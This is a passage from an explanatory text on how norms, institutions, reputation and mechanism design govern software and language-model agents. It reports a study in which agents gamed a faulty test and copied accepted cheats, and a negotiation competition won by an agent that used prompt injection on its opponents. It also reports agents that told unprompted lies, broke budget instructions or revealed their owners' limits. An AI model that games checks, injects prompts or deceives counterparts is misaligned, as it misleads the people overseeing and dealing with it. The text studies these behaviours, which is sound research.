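An electronic institution records what agents do and enforces the rules they share. The idea grew out of a model of a Spanish fish market in Noriega's *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997), and Carles Sierra, Marc Esteva and others helped develop the idea further. Noriega later compared an institution to "a nicely fenced plot in an open field", where agents can deal with one another safely.

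*An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* divides an institution's design into four parts. A dialogical framework defines the agents' roles and the kinds of message they may exchange. Scenes are the separate activities, each with its own script. A performative structure connects the scenes and determines who may move between them. Normative rules attach consequences, such as a duty to pay, to agents' actions.

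In the fish market, sellers register their fish in one scene and buyers gain admission in another. They then meet in the auction room and settle their accounts after the auction. The scripts refer to roles such as "buyer", so the designer does not need to know in advance who will take part. According to Noriega and Sierra (1999), in *Auctions and Multi-agent Systems*, the institution's own agents mediate, while buyers and sellers can be people or software.

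The auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody bids. Suppose a box of fish opens at €30 and the price falls by €1 at a time. If two agents bid €22 at the same time, the auctioneer raises the price to, say, €25 and starts lowering it again. If a single agent bids €22 and has enough credit, it gets the fish. An agent that bids more than it can pay must pay a fine, and the institution expels it if it cannot pay the fine.

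In later versions, every visiting agent communicates through a governor, a program that belongs to the institution. The governor passes on a message only if the agent's role, the current scene and the agent's outstanding duties allow it, so the host does not have to rely on the good intentions of whoever wrote the agent. If a buyer's agent bids before being admitted, the bid never reaches the auctioneer. An agent that has won fish cannot leave until it has settled its account.

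A governor cannot stop two buyers from agreeing by telephone not to bid against each other, nor can it check whether the fish is fresh. Language-model agents add a further difficulty because they tend to negotiate in ordinary English. A bid is easy to check, but a single paragraph of English may contain an offer, a lie and a prompt injection. An institution would have to restrict such agents to fixed forms of message, which makes them less useful, or use another language model as the governor, which strangers could try to manipulate.

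### Reputation, and how to lose a bad one

Programmers often try to make forbidden behaviour impossible. In the introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen argue that a system also needs to specify what should happen when agents do something forbidden. They describe a definition by the logician Alan Anderson, which in simplified form is

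O(*p*) = □(¬*p* → *S*).

Anderson defined *p* as obligatory if failing to do *p* necessarily leads to a sanction *S*. Critics objected that many violations go unpunished, and Anderson replied that *S* need only mean that something bad has happened. This answers the logical objection, but a community still has to find someone willing to punish violations.

Reputation makes shared norms easy to enforce, because each member only has to avoid agents that have cheated others. Suppose a seller's agent earns $20 from each honest sale and expects another 100 sales. If it takes John's $400 and sends nothing, and every later customer hears about it, the seller gains $400 but loses $2,000 in future profits. More generally, if *g* is the gain from cheating, *v* the profit per sale and *n* the number of sales still to come, cheating pays only when *g* > *nv*.

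This calculation assumes that the seller cannot change its name. If it can get a new identity at cost *e* and carry on as before, cheating is profitable whenever *g* > *e*. If accounts are free, *e* is zero and the threat of a bad reputation does not deter cheating.

A community can deter cheats from returning under new identities by demanding a deposit from newcomers or limiting them to small sales until they have a good record. A deposit has to cover everything a seller could steal before the first complaint, which may be much more than John's $400. Honest newcomers have to pay it too, so the community becomes less open. Giving each owner only one identity in each community would be fairer. Telescript's authorities made agents traceable to their owners. A provider of delegation credentials could issue one lasting pseudonym per owner, so that shops could recognise a cheat without learning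 his name.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, had no such limit when it opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Someone with 88 accounts can use 87 of them to praise the other, and can abandon any account that gets a bad reputation.

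Reputation also assumes that an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. But the owner or vendor of a language-model agent can replace the model overnight and keep the agent's name. A thousand honest sales then show that the previous model was reliable, and perhaps that the owner is.

### Which of the four suits strangers?

| | Openness to strangers | Cost of enforcement | Ability to change |
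|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws | Low, unless newcomers gain by obeying | None if all obey, but there is no remedy if they do not | Low, because the designer has to find a new law |
| Commitments | High, if the agents agree on what messages mean | Moderate, because someone must keep records and settle disputes | High, because the parties can make, cancel or transfer them |
| Electronic institutions | High for agents that accept the roles and messages | High, because the institution checks every message | Moderate, because the operator can change the rules for everyone |
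| Reputation | Low if newcomers have to prove themselves, and risky if they do not | Low for the host, but the first victims pay | High, because members can change their minds about what to punish |

In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) recommend laws that constrain agents no more than necessary, so that an agent with a new goal can change its behaviour without interfering with the others.

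For John's purchase, it seems best to combine an institution with a published record of broken commitments. The institution could check who owns the agents and record the shop's commitment, and the published record would give other customers a reason to avoid the shop if it broke that commitment. Checking every message is worthwhile in an auction, where one false bid spoils the sale for everybody, but probably not for a question about opening hours.

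### Conventions that nobody wrote

Communities also develop norms that no designer chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024) with groups of 24 language-model agents. In each step, two agents drawn at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see the results of its own last five meetings, but did not know that it belonged to a group.

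Groups based on each of the four models nevertheless settled on a single letter, three of them by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents did so too. In a version with two letters, agents based on one of the models kept a letter after a match 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time, so once one letter became slightly more common, the whole group soon adopted it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also found that groups of agents agreed quickly, between two and 28 times as fast as a standard mathematical model of the same game, although agents based on one small language model failed to agree in one of three runs.

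A group may favour a convention that its members did not prefer individually, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this. Ashery and colleagues found that agents with no initial preference between two letters came to favour one of them as a group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later ran simulations based on the choices of four models (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2025). Choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents behaved almost identically whichever model they used, but groups based on two of the models tended to settle on "her" and groups based on the other two on "his". Larger groups were more predictable.

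A committed minority can overturn a convention. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In the benchmarking study, six committed agents took 162 interactions to overturn a convention held by 24, and someone who can open 88 accounts could easily supply six agents.

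In these experiments, agents give up nothing by following the norm. An agent earns points by agreeing with others, whichever letter they use, much as a driver benefits from keeping to the usual side of the road. The experiments do not show that agents would spontaneously adopt a norm such as Koster's, which requires each of them to give something up.

### How cheating spreads

A harmful norm can spread when following it brings a reward. Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

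Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One test of its code expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. An agent might cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for that one input.

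Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their members' work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a statement in the team's instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who were given this statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it.

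Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone could be misleading, since some problems may tempt every team more than others, but Vaid also planted cheats in some records and not in others. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for the older gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

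Rejecting a cheat helped, but not enough. The figures below come from separate experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |
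| An unlabelled cheat, and an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In the experiments where software assigned the labels automatically, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected, though they were far more likely to copy one marked as accepted.

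Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. The first is that agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often gave this as their reason when they wrote out their reasoning. The second is that agents can learn from the record how to get past the test, even from cheats that were rejected. If the second explanation is right, deleting rejected cheats from the record should help more than labelling them, though this is untested. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has also passed hidden tests.

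Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warning had to be in the team chat, since a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, at least for a while. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

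In the largest experiment, each agent in a network of 256 could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

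Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites a different study in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the agents worked as teammates in a system that one researcher had set up. Agents from different owners might trust one another's examples less. But the governor of an electronic institution, like the test, is an automatic check that accepts or rejects what agents do. If it wrongly accepts an action, the other members may treat that action as the norm.

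### Do agent communities have a social life of their own?

In 2004, South African researchers who had extended the Clippy framework to mobile agents thought it plausible that a community of agents could have a social life of its own. Moltbook is the largest test of this idea so far outside a laboratory. De Marzo and colleagues collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months, written by about 185,000 active agents.

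Much of the agents' activity resembles that on a human forum. A few posts attract most of the comments, and interest in a post fades over time as it does on Twitter. But a post with ten times as many comments received only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Most discussions were shallow, with agents replying to the original post more than to one another.

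Such patterns do not show that the agents influenced one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting changes in what agents wrote and found very few. The agents largely ignored feedback and did not adapt to those they talked to. No stable leaders emerged, and the community had no shared memory of who its influential members were.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the activity of 148,000 agents in the first month. They found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. The two teams may partly disagree about what counts as influence, since an agent that reads a forum's recent posts before writing can imitate the local style without changing how it behaves elsewhere. That would not explain why one team found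 agents sensitive to rewards and the other found them indifferent to feedback. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), a smaller study, points to fairly weak enforcement. It found that 18.4 per cent of posts contained wording that could prompt other agents to act, and that replies endorsed such posts more often than they enforced a norm.

It is also unclear how much of this activity was the agents' own. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some people got round the platform's checks to run spam campaigns. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate human influence from the agents' own activity. The agents normally wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between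 an agent's posts divided by the average gap. By this test, 15.3 per cent of the agents with enough posts looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

The lower figure is probably too low, because agents can decide not to post when they wake. An autonomous agent that posted at random half the times it woke would score about 0.71, well above the limit of 0.5, and so would not be counted as autonomous. The evidence about the famous episodes is harder to dismiss. Agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare war on humanity, but none of the six episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments until the platform intervened.

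The conjecture was therefore partly right. Groups of agents form conventions that nobody designed, and they pick up bad habits that their members rarely show alone. Moltbook provides much weaker evidence that agents have a social life independent of their owners, and its number of weekly active agents has fallen by more than 90% since launch. A better test would limit each owner to one agent and record which posts a human requested.

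## May an agent bluff when it negotiates?

Two agents can follow every norm of a marketplace and still want different prices. Suppose John will pay up to $450 for a camera and the shop would sell it for as little as $380. John's agent should keep his limit secret, but it could go further and bluff by saying that it cannot pay more than $400. The shop's agent may say that it cannot go below $430. If neither agent moves from its stated limit, there is no sale, and John and the shop miss a deal worth $70 to them together.

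Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, treated bluffing as a design problem. They imagined the companies that build agents meeting to choose bargaining rules, and they looked for rules under which a selfish agent gains nothing by lying. Economists call such rules incentive-compatible. Unlike the social laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz, these rules do not depend on obedient agents, because companies have no reason to program their agents to lie even though they can.

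### Two postmen

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, explain the theory using postmen as an example. Two agents start at a post office with letters to deliver and must return there afterwards. Their effort depends only on how far they walk, not on how many letters they carry, so they may save effort by exchanging letters before they leave.

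A *deal* is a division of all the letters between the two agents. Its *utility* to an agent is the cost it saves:

*Uᵢ* = *c*(*Tᵢ*) − *c*(*Dᵢ*)

Here *Tᵢ* is the set of letters that agent *i* brought, *Dᵢ* is the set it delivers under the deal, and *c* is the length of the shortest round trip. If the talks fail, both agents deliver their own letters and save nothing, so neither will accept a deal with a negative utility. Among the other deals, the rule picks the one with the highest product, *U*₁ × *U*₂. This favours deals that help both sides. Savings of 3 and 3 give a product of 9, while savings of 5 and 1 give only 5, although both pairs total 6.

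The agents can reach this deal by haggling. In each round both propose a deal, and neither may ask for more than it did before. Each agent works out what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal, as a fraction of what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the smaller fraction concedes. The agents need to know each other's letters to calculate these fractions, so they start by announcing them, and an agent can lie in its announcement.

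Suppose both agents have letters for house *b*, which is 1 unit from the post office, and for house *c*, which is 2 units away in the opposite direction. Alone, each agent would walk 2 + 4 = 6 units. The table compares the deals when both agents are honest with the same deals when the first agent hides its letter for *b* and so appears to need to walk only 4 units.

| Deal | Savings if both are honest | Product | Apparent savings if the first agent hides its letter | Product |
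|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goes to *b*, second to *c* | 4 and 2 | 8 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| First goes to *c*, second to *b* | 2 and 4 | 8 | 0 and 4 | 0 |
| First delivers everything | 0 and 6 | 0 | −2 and 6 | Unacceptable |
| Second delivers everything | 6 and 0 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 |

When both agents are honest, two deals tie for the highest product and the agents toss a coin. Each then walks 2 or 4, an average of 3. When the first agent lies, only one deal has the highest product, and it sends the liar to *b*. The liar walks 2 and delivers its hidden letter while it is there. The honest agent walks 4, so on average the lie shortens the liar's walk by 1 and lengthens the honest agent's by 1.

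If the rule instead has one agent deliver everything, chosen by a weighted lottery, the product is highest when both agents have the same expected saving. Let *p* be the first agent's chance of doing the work. If both agents are honest, 6 − 6*p* = 6 − 6(1 − *p*), so *p* is one half and each agent again expects to walk 3. If the first agent hides its letter, the equation becomes 4 − 6*p* = 6 − 6(1 − *p*), and *p* falls to one third. But whenever the other agent does the round, the first must still take its hidden letter to *b*, a walk of 2. Its expected cost is therefore ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 2, or about 3.33, compared with 3 if it had told the truth.

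The lottery removes the reason for lying, but it does not protect the honest agent if the other one lies anyway. The honest agent would then have a two-in-three chance of doing the whole round and would expect to walk 4.

### Which lies pay?

An agent can also invent letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an invented letter a *phantom* if the agent could not produce it when asked, and a *decoy* if it could. In their lecture *Consenting Agents*, the decoy is a note the postman scribbles on the spot, telling the resident they may have won a sweepstake.

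Whether an agent gains by lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine. For delivering letters on any map, the cost is *subadditive*, which means that doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. For querying a shared database, the cost is also *concave*, so an extra task never adds more cost to a set than to a smaller set inside it. For sending faxes, where an agent pays once for each number it calls, the cost is *modular*, meaning that the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share.

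| Tasks | Lie | Fixed split | One agent does everything, by lottery | Any split, with a lottery over who does which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (subadditive) | Hiding | Can pay | Never pays | Can pay |
| | Phantom | Can pay | Never pays if the fine is heavy | Never pays if the fine is heavy |
| | Decoy | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Database queries (concave) | Hiding | Can pay | Never pays | Can pay |
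| | Phantom or decoy | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Faxes (modular) | Hiding | Can pay | Never pays | Can pay |
| | Phantom or decoy | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

The fine works against phantom letters because a lottery may assign their delivery to the other agent, which will then ask for a letter that does not exist. The strongest result is for concave tasks: if a lottery picks one agent to do everything, no lie benefits the agent that tells it, even one that combines hidden and invented tasks.

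An agent can gain from a decoy despite the lottery when the streets form a loop. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the first agent's own round has length 6, the second agent's has length 4, and a joint round has length 7. Honest agents save 3 between them, or 1.5 each. The first agent then invents a letter for a house that is on its own round but off the joint route. The joint round now appears to have length 9, and the lottery makes the first agent slightly less likely to have to do it. If it is chosen, it skips the invented letter. Its real saving rises to 1.72, while the other agent's falls to 0.5. An agent only has to know that its own round is the longer one to find a decoy that may help it and cannot hurt it.

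These results rest on strong assumptions. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) assumes that there are only two agents, that each could do all its tasks alone, and that neither gets in the other's way. It also assumes that both know the map, that each can check whether the other kept its promises, and that past and future dealings do not matter. Both agents also have to trust the lottery. They care only about the average distance they walk, so a certain walk of 3 is as good to them as an even chance of 6 or nothing, although a courier with a deadline might not consider these options equal.

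### Can the same idea work for prices?

The shop loses every dollar that John saves by haggling over a camera. Rosenschein and Zlotkin acknowledge that lying is harder to prevent when agents' goals conflict like this, but they describe a simple solution for competing sellers, the second-price auction.

Suppose three telephone companies can carry a call for 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the cheapest company may bid 21 cents, hoping for a larger profit, and lose the call to a company with higher costs. If the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, the cheapest company gets 20 cents whether it bids 18 or 19. Bidding above its true price can only make it lose the call, and bidding below might make it carry the call at a loss. The customer pays two cents more than the cheapest company needed, but the companies no longer have to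 spend money guessing one another's bids.

John's agent could invite sealed bids from three camera shops in the same way. But it could cheat by telling the winner that the second-lowest bid was lower than it was, so someone both sides trust, such as the operator of an electronic institution, would have to open the bids.

With one buyer and one seller, there is no second bid to use. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side knows only its own price limit, no voluntary bargaining rule can in general make honesty each side's best strategy and also complete every worthwhile sale without outside money. Some room for bluffing, or some lost sales, will therefore remain.

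### Do deceitful agents win?

Rosenschein and Zlotkin expected agents to calculate correctly and to lie only when lying benefited them. Language-model agents do neither reliably, so researchers have had to run experiments to learn how these agents bargain.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent bargained with every other one over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. The organisers scored how much value an agent won for itself, how much the two sides created together, how quickly they agreed, and how the opponent rated the encounter.

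The agent that won the most for itself cheated by putting a prompt injection in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. If an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation teacher Chris Voss. Opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with, which ruined its overall score.

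The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep opponents from reading its plans. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

This result only partly favours honest agents. The cheating agent lost because the organisers gave marks for being pleasant to deal with, and a shop interested only in profit would have chosen it. Each encounter was also separate, so opponents could not warn others about the cheat or refuse to deal with it again. Agents instructed to be warmer reached more deals but gained less from each, while more dominant agents gained more.

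Language-model agents also say false things for no gain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents could not consult them once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely explained that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. Incentive-compatible rules would not have prevented this, because they work by removing the motive to lie, and here there was none.

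### Agents that reveal or spend too much

A careless agent may be a greater risk to its owner than an overly honest one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real electronic goods, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from 20 per cent above retail to 20 per cent below wholesale. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, across 50 products and for up to 30 rounds.

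Buyers' agents had instructions to refuse any deal above their budget, and sellers' agents to refuse any price below cost. Most models usually obeyed. The worst, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 broke the rule in about 6 per cent of cases in each role, and DeepSeek-V3 in less than 1 per cent. Agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price and they should have walked away, so the overspending would hurt the owners with the least money.

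Agents with plenty of money had a different problem. Some paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked, although they had been instructed to avoid revealing it unless necessary. The seller then aimed for the budget instead of the list price. If a laptop's list price is $1,000, an owner with $1,200 to spend would do better if the seller didn't know about the extra $200.

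Buyers' agents also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues think the agents with larger budgets settled too early. But part of the gap may arise because a buyer with little money can only complete a purchase at a deep discount. Some of the weaker models instead kept haggling until the 30 rounds ran out, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

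These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. A delegation token can also block purchases over budget, whichever model the owner uses.

### Is a bluff a lie?

John's agent can avoid bluffing without telling the shop everything. It can decline to state his limit, offer $400 and wait. Other tactics are plainly wrong. Claiming that a rival shop has offered $390 when none has is a false statement about the world, and a prompt injection is an attack on the other side's agent. The hard case is a false statement about what John himself is willing to pay.

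The usual defence of bluffing is that everyone knows the convention. Experienced bargainers do not take "that's my final offer" literally, just as poker players do not complain when an opponent bets on a weak hand. Lawyers must not lie about material facts on a client's behalf, but the American Bar Association's model rules say that people ordinarily do not take statements about an acceptable settlement as statements of fact. If a lawyer may bluff for a client, it seems odd to forbid John's agent to bluff for John, especially against a shop assistant who bluffs every day.

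One agent's bluff in Project Deal was harmless because nobody who had read its advertisement could have believed the bluff. An employee had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, then pleaded "I ain't got much" and bargained the price down from $75 to $65.

But the convention excuses a bluff only if the other side knows the convention. Someone selling an old camera online may assume that a program reports its owner's true limit. By Moor's test, impartial people might accept a policy that lets practised negotiators bluff one another, but they would be less willing to let software bluff people who do not realise that it can.

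Agents also differ from people in ways that make a stricter standard reasonable. A person may bluff in a few negotiations a week, but a vendor can use a successful bluff in millions, and the agent isn't embarrassed when caught. John also relies on the same agent to tell him honestly how the negotiation went. Training it to deceive shops convincingly might make it less honest with him, although none of these experiments tested that.

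The best argument against the stricter standard is that it would cost owners money. How much is unclear, because none of the experiments compared agents that were allowed to bluff with agents that were not. The closest evidence comes from Project Deal, where some owners asked for aggressive bargaining. Their agents did not sell significantly more, and any difference in price was too small to tell from chance. However, aggressive bargaining is not the same as bluffing, and a small advantage could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

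On balance, an agent that negotiates with a person should not misstate its owner's limit. Keeping the limit secret protects the owner almost as well, and the person may not know that bluffing is expected. If two agents meet on a platform that openly allows bluffing, it is hard to say who has been wronged. The objection to bluffing there is that it is wasteful, as in the case of John's lost camera.

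Rosenschein and Zlotkin mention a newspaper article about agents that lie for their owners, such as a scheduling agent that invents an appointment to get a meeting moved. They thought the article had missed the point, because under well-chosen rules "it just won't be rational for them to deceive". In theory, this is a better safeguard than asking every vendor to build a scrupulous agent. But a platform can use it only for the kinds of bargaining where such rules exist, and the question of what an agent should do in other kinds remains open.

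### When one side has the better agent

Even if no agent lies, the stronger one tends to get the better price. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on 39 products for which every pair had reached a deal. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself, weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more when they bought from it and received 7 to 14 per cent less when they sold to it. These are percentages of the price, so the seller's profit fell by a larger percentage. The totals include homes, which affect them far more than telephones do.

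Project Deal found a similar gap with cheaper goods. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

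The owners hardly noticed the difference, rating deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. Their preferences may have depended on the items as much as the prices, and 28 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, if owners cannot tell that their agent is bargaining badly, they will not know to replace it.

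Zhu and colleagues expect a mismatch between agents, as shoppers use small models on their phones against merchants with large models in data centres. If shoppers lost a few per cent on each purchase, the losses would add up. People have always been free to hire a better negotiator, but a client can ask about a lawyer's record, and most disputes do not pit a large company's lawyer against a customer who has none.

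An agent may lose more money by searching badly than by bargaining badly. If it never finds the cheapest shop, it will pay too much however well it haggles. Researchers can study this problem in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft where customers' agents must search for businesses and make enquiries before they negotiate and pay. Its designers also wanted to measure how easily one side can manipulate the other.

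Vendors could help by telling owners which model represents them and how it performs against others. Shops could post fixed prices, so that a strong agent gains nothing by haggling. Where several sellers or buyers compete, a second-price auction also removes the strong agent's advantage, because the best strategy is to state one's true price, which a small model can do as well as a large one. The agent still has to learn from its owner what he wants and what it is worth to him. In Project Deal, after an interview of less than ten minutes, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

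## Can moral judgement be built into the agent itself?

Marketplace rules can remove the reason to lie in only some kinds of bargaining, so whether John's agent deals honestly may depend on the agent itself. Researchers have tried to build moral judgement into agents, at first by writing rules for them to reason with and more recently by training language models. Philosophers disagree about whether the result could ever be a moral agent.

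### Can a program be a moral agent?

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a program can do good or evil without having a mind. To count as an agent, it needs three properties:

- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

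Whether a program has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer chooses to look at. Suppose John's language-model agent is more cautious at the third shop after a bad experience at the second. John sees only what the agent does, so to him it looks adaptable. An engineer at the vendor sees that the numbers inside the model have not changed and only the text it works from has grown. On this theory both descriptions are correct, each at its own level.

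Morality then becomes a threshold on something the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is Koster's limit of one page a minute, a crawler that requests two pages within a minute even once is evil. That seems harsh, and people must still choose the threshold.

Floridi and Sanders separate this kind of morality from responsibility. A program can be the source of an evil act, and in that sense accountable for it, without deserving blame. They think animals and organisations can be moral agents in the same way. This separation is useful partly because people can repair or delete a harmful program without first deciding whether it meant harm.

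Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from the traditional account of action, which has five conditions. The agent must (1) have a mental state that includes an intention to act and (2) do something outwardly; (3) the mental state must cause the outward behaviour; (4) the behaviour must have an effect; and (5) the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers plausibly meet the last four. For example, changes inside a computer may cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine.

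Johnson argues that computers fail the first condition because intentions arise from freedom. Two people may have the same beliefs about a third and the same desire to stop that person, yet only one picks up a gun, because only one freely formed the intention. Cognitive scientists and computer ethicists can reply that some learning programs are not fully determined either. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this indeterminacy resembles human freedom. That is a good reason for doubt, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

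Johnson does not regard programs as morally neutral, though. People design a landmine to explode under pressure. When it kills a child years after a war, the designer, the soldier who laid it and the device have all contributed to the death. She therefore calls computers "moral entities" and wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together.

The two sides disagree less than it appears, since both think people can judge a program's behaviour morally and neither blames the program. The dispute matters more for the program's designers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether an agent that rewrites its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Johnson would say no. She imagines a program that learns better ways to plant worms in other people's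 computers, and argues that a designer who cannot foresee what such a program will do has simply taken a risk.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Designers can work without settling this question. In 2006 James Moor, the philosopher who proposed just consequentialism, distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers have ruled out bad behaviour. John's agent is implicitly ethical in a small way, because its delegation token prevents it from overspending, but it does not represent overspending as wrong. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them. Moor put beings with consciousness, intentions and free will in a separate category, full ethical agents, so a designer can attempt an explicit agent without claiming to have built a full one.

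Implicit designs work best when a machine can easily tell whether a rule applies. Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, give the laws of war as a case where this is difficult. A rule against attacking civilians is hard to build into a weapon because the weapon must first recognise a civilian.

They also describe a less serious problem, which they call "the lying personal assistant". Three people's agents are trying to arrange a meeting, but one person is busy at a certain time. He does not mind if the second person knows why, but the third must not find out. His agent has to balance his privacy against the group's need to agree on a time, and a rule that always favoured one would sometimes give a bad result.

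### A philosophy for spacecraft

Rose and Huhns (2001) proposed one of the earlier designs for an explicit agent in *Philosophical Agents*. They were thinking of distant space missions, where software must make decisions without waiting for instructions from Earth and is too complicated to prove correct. People would have to trust the software, and Rose and Huhns thought this was possible if people understood and agreed with its principles.

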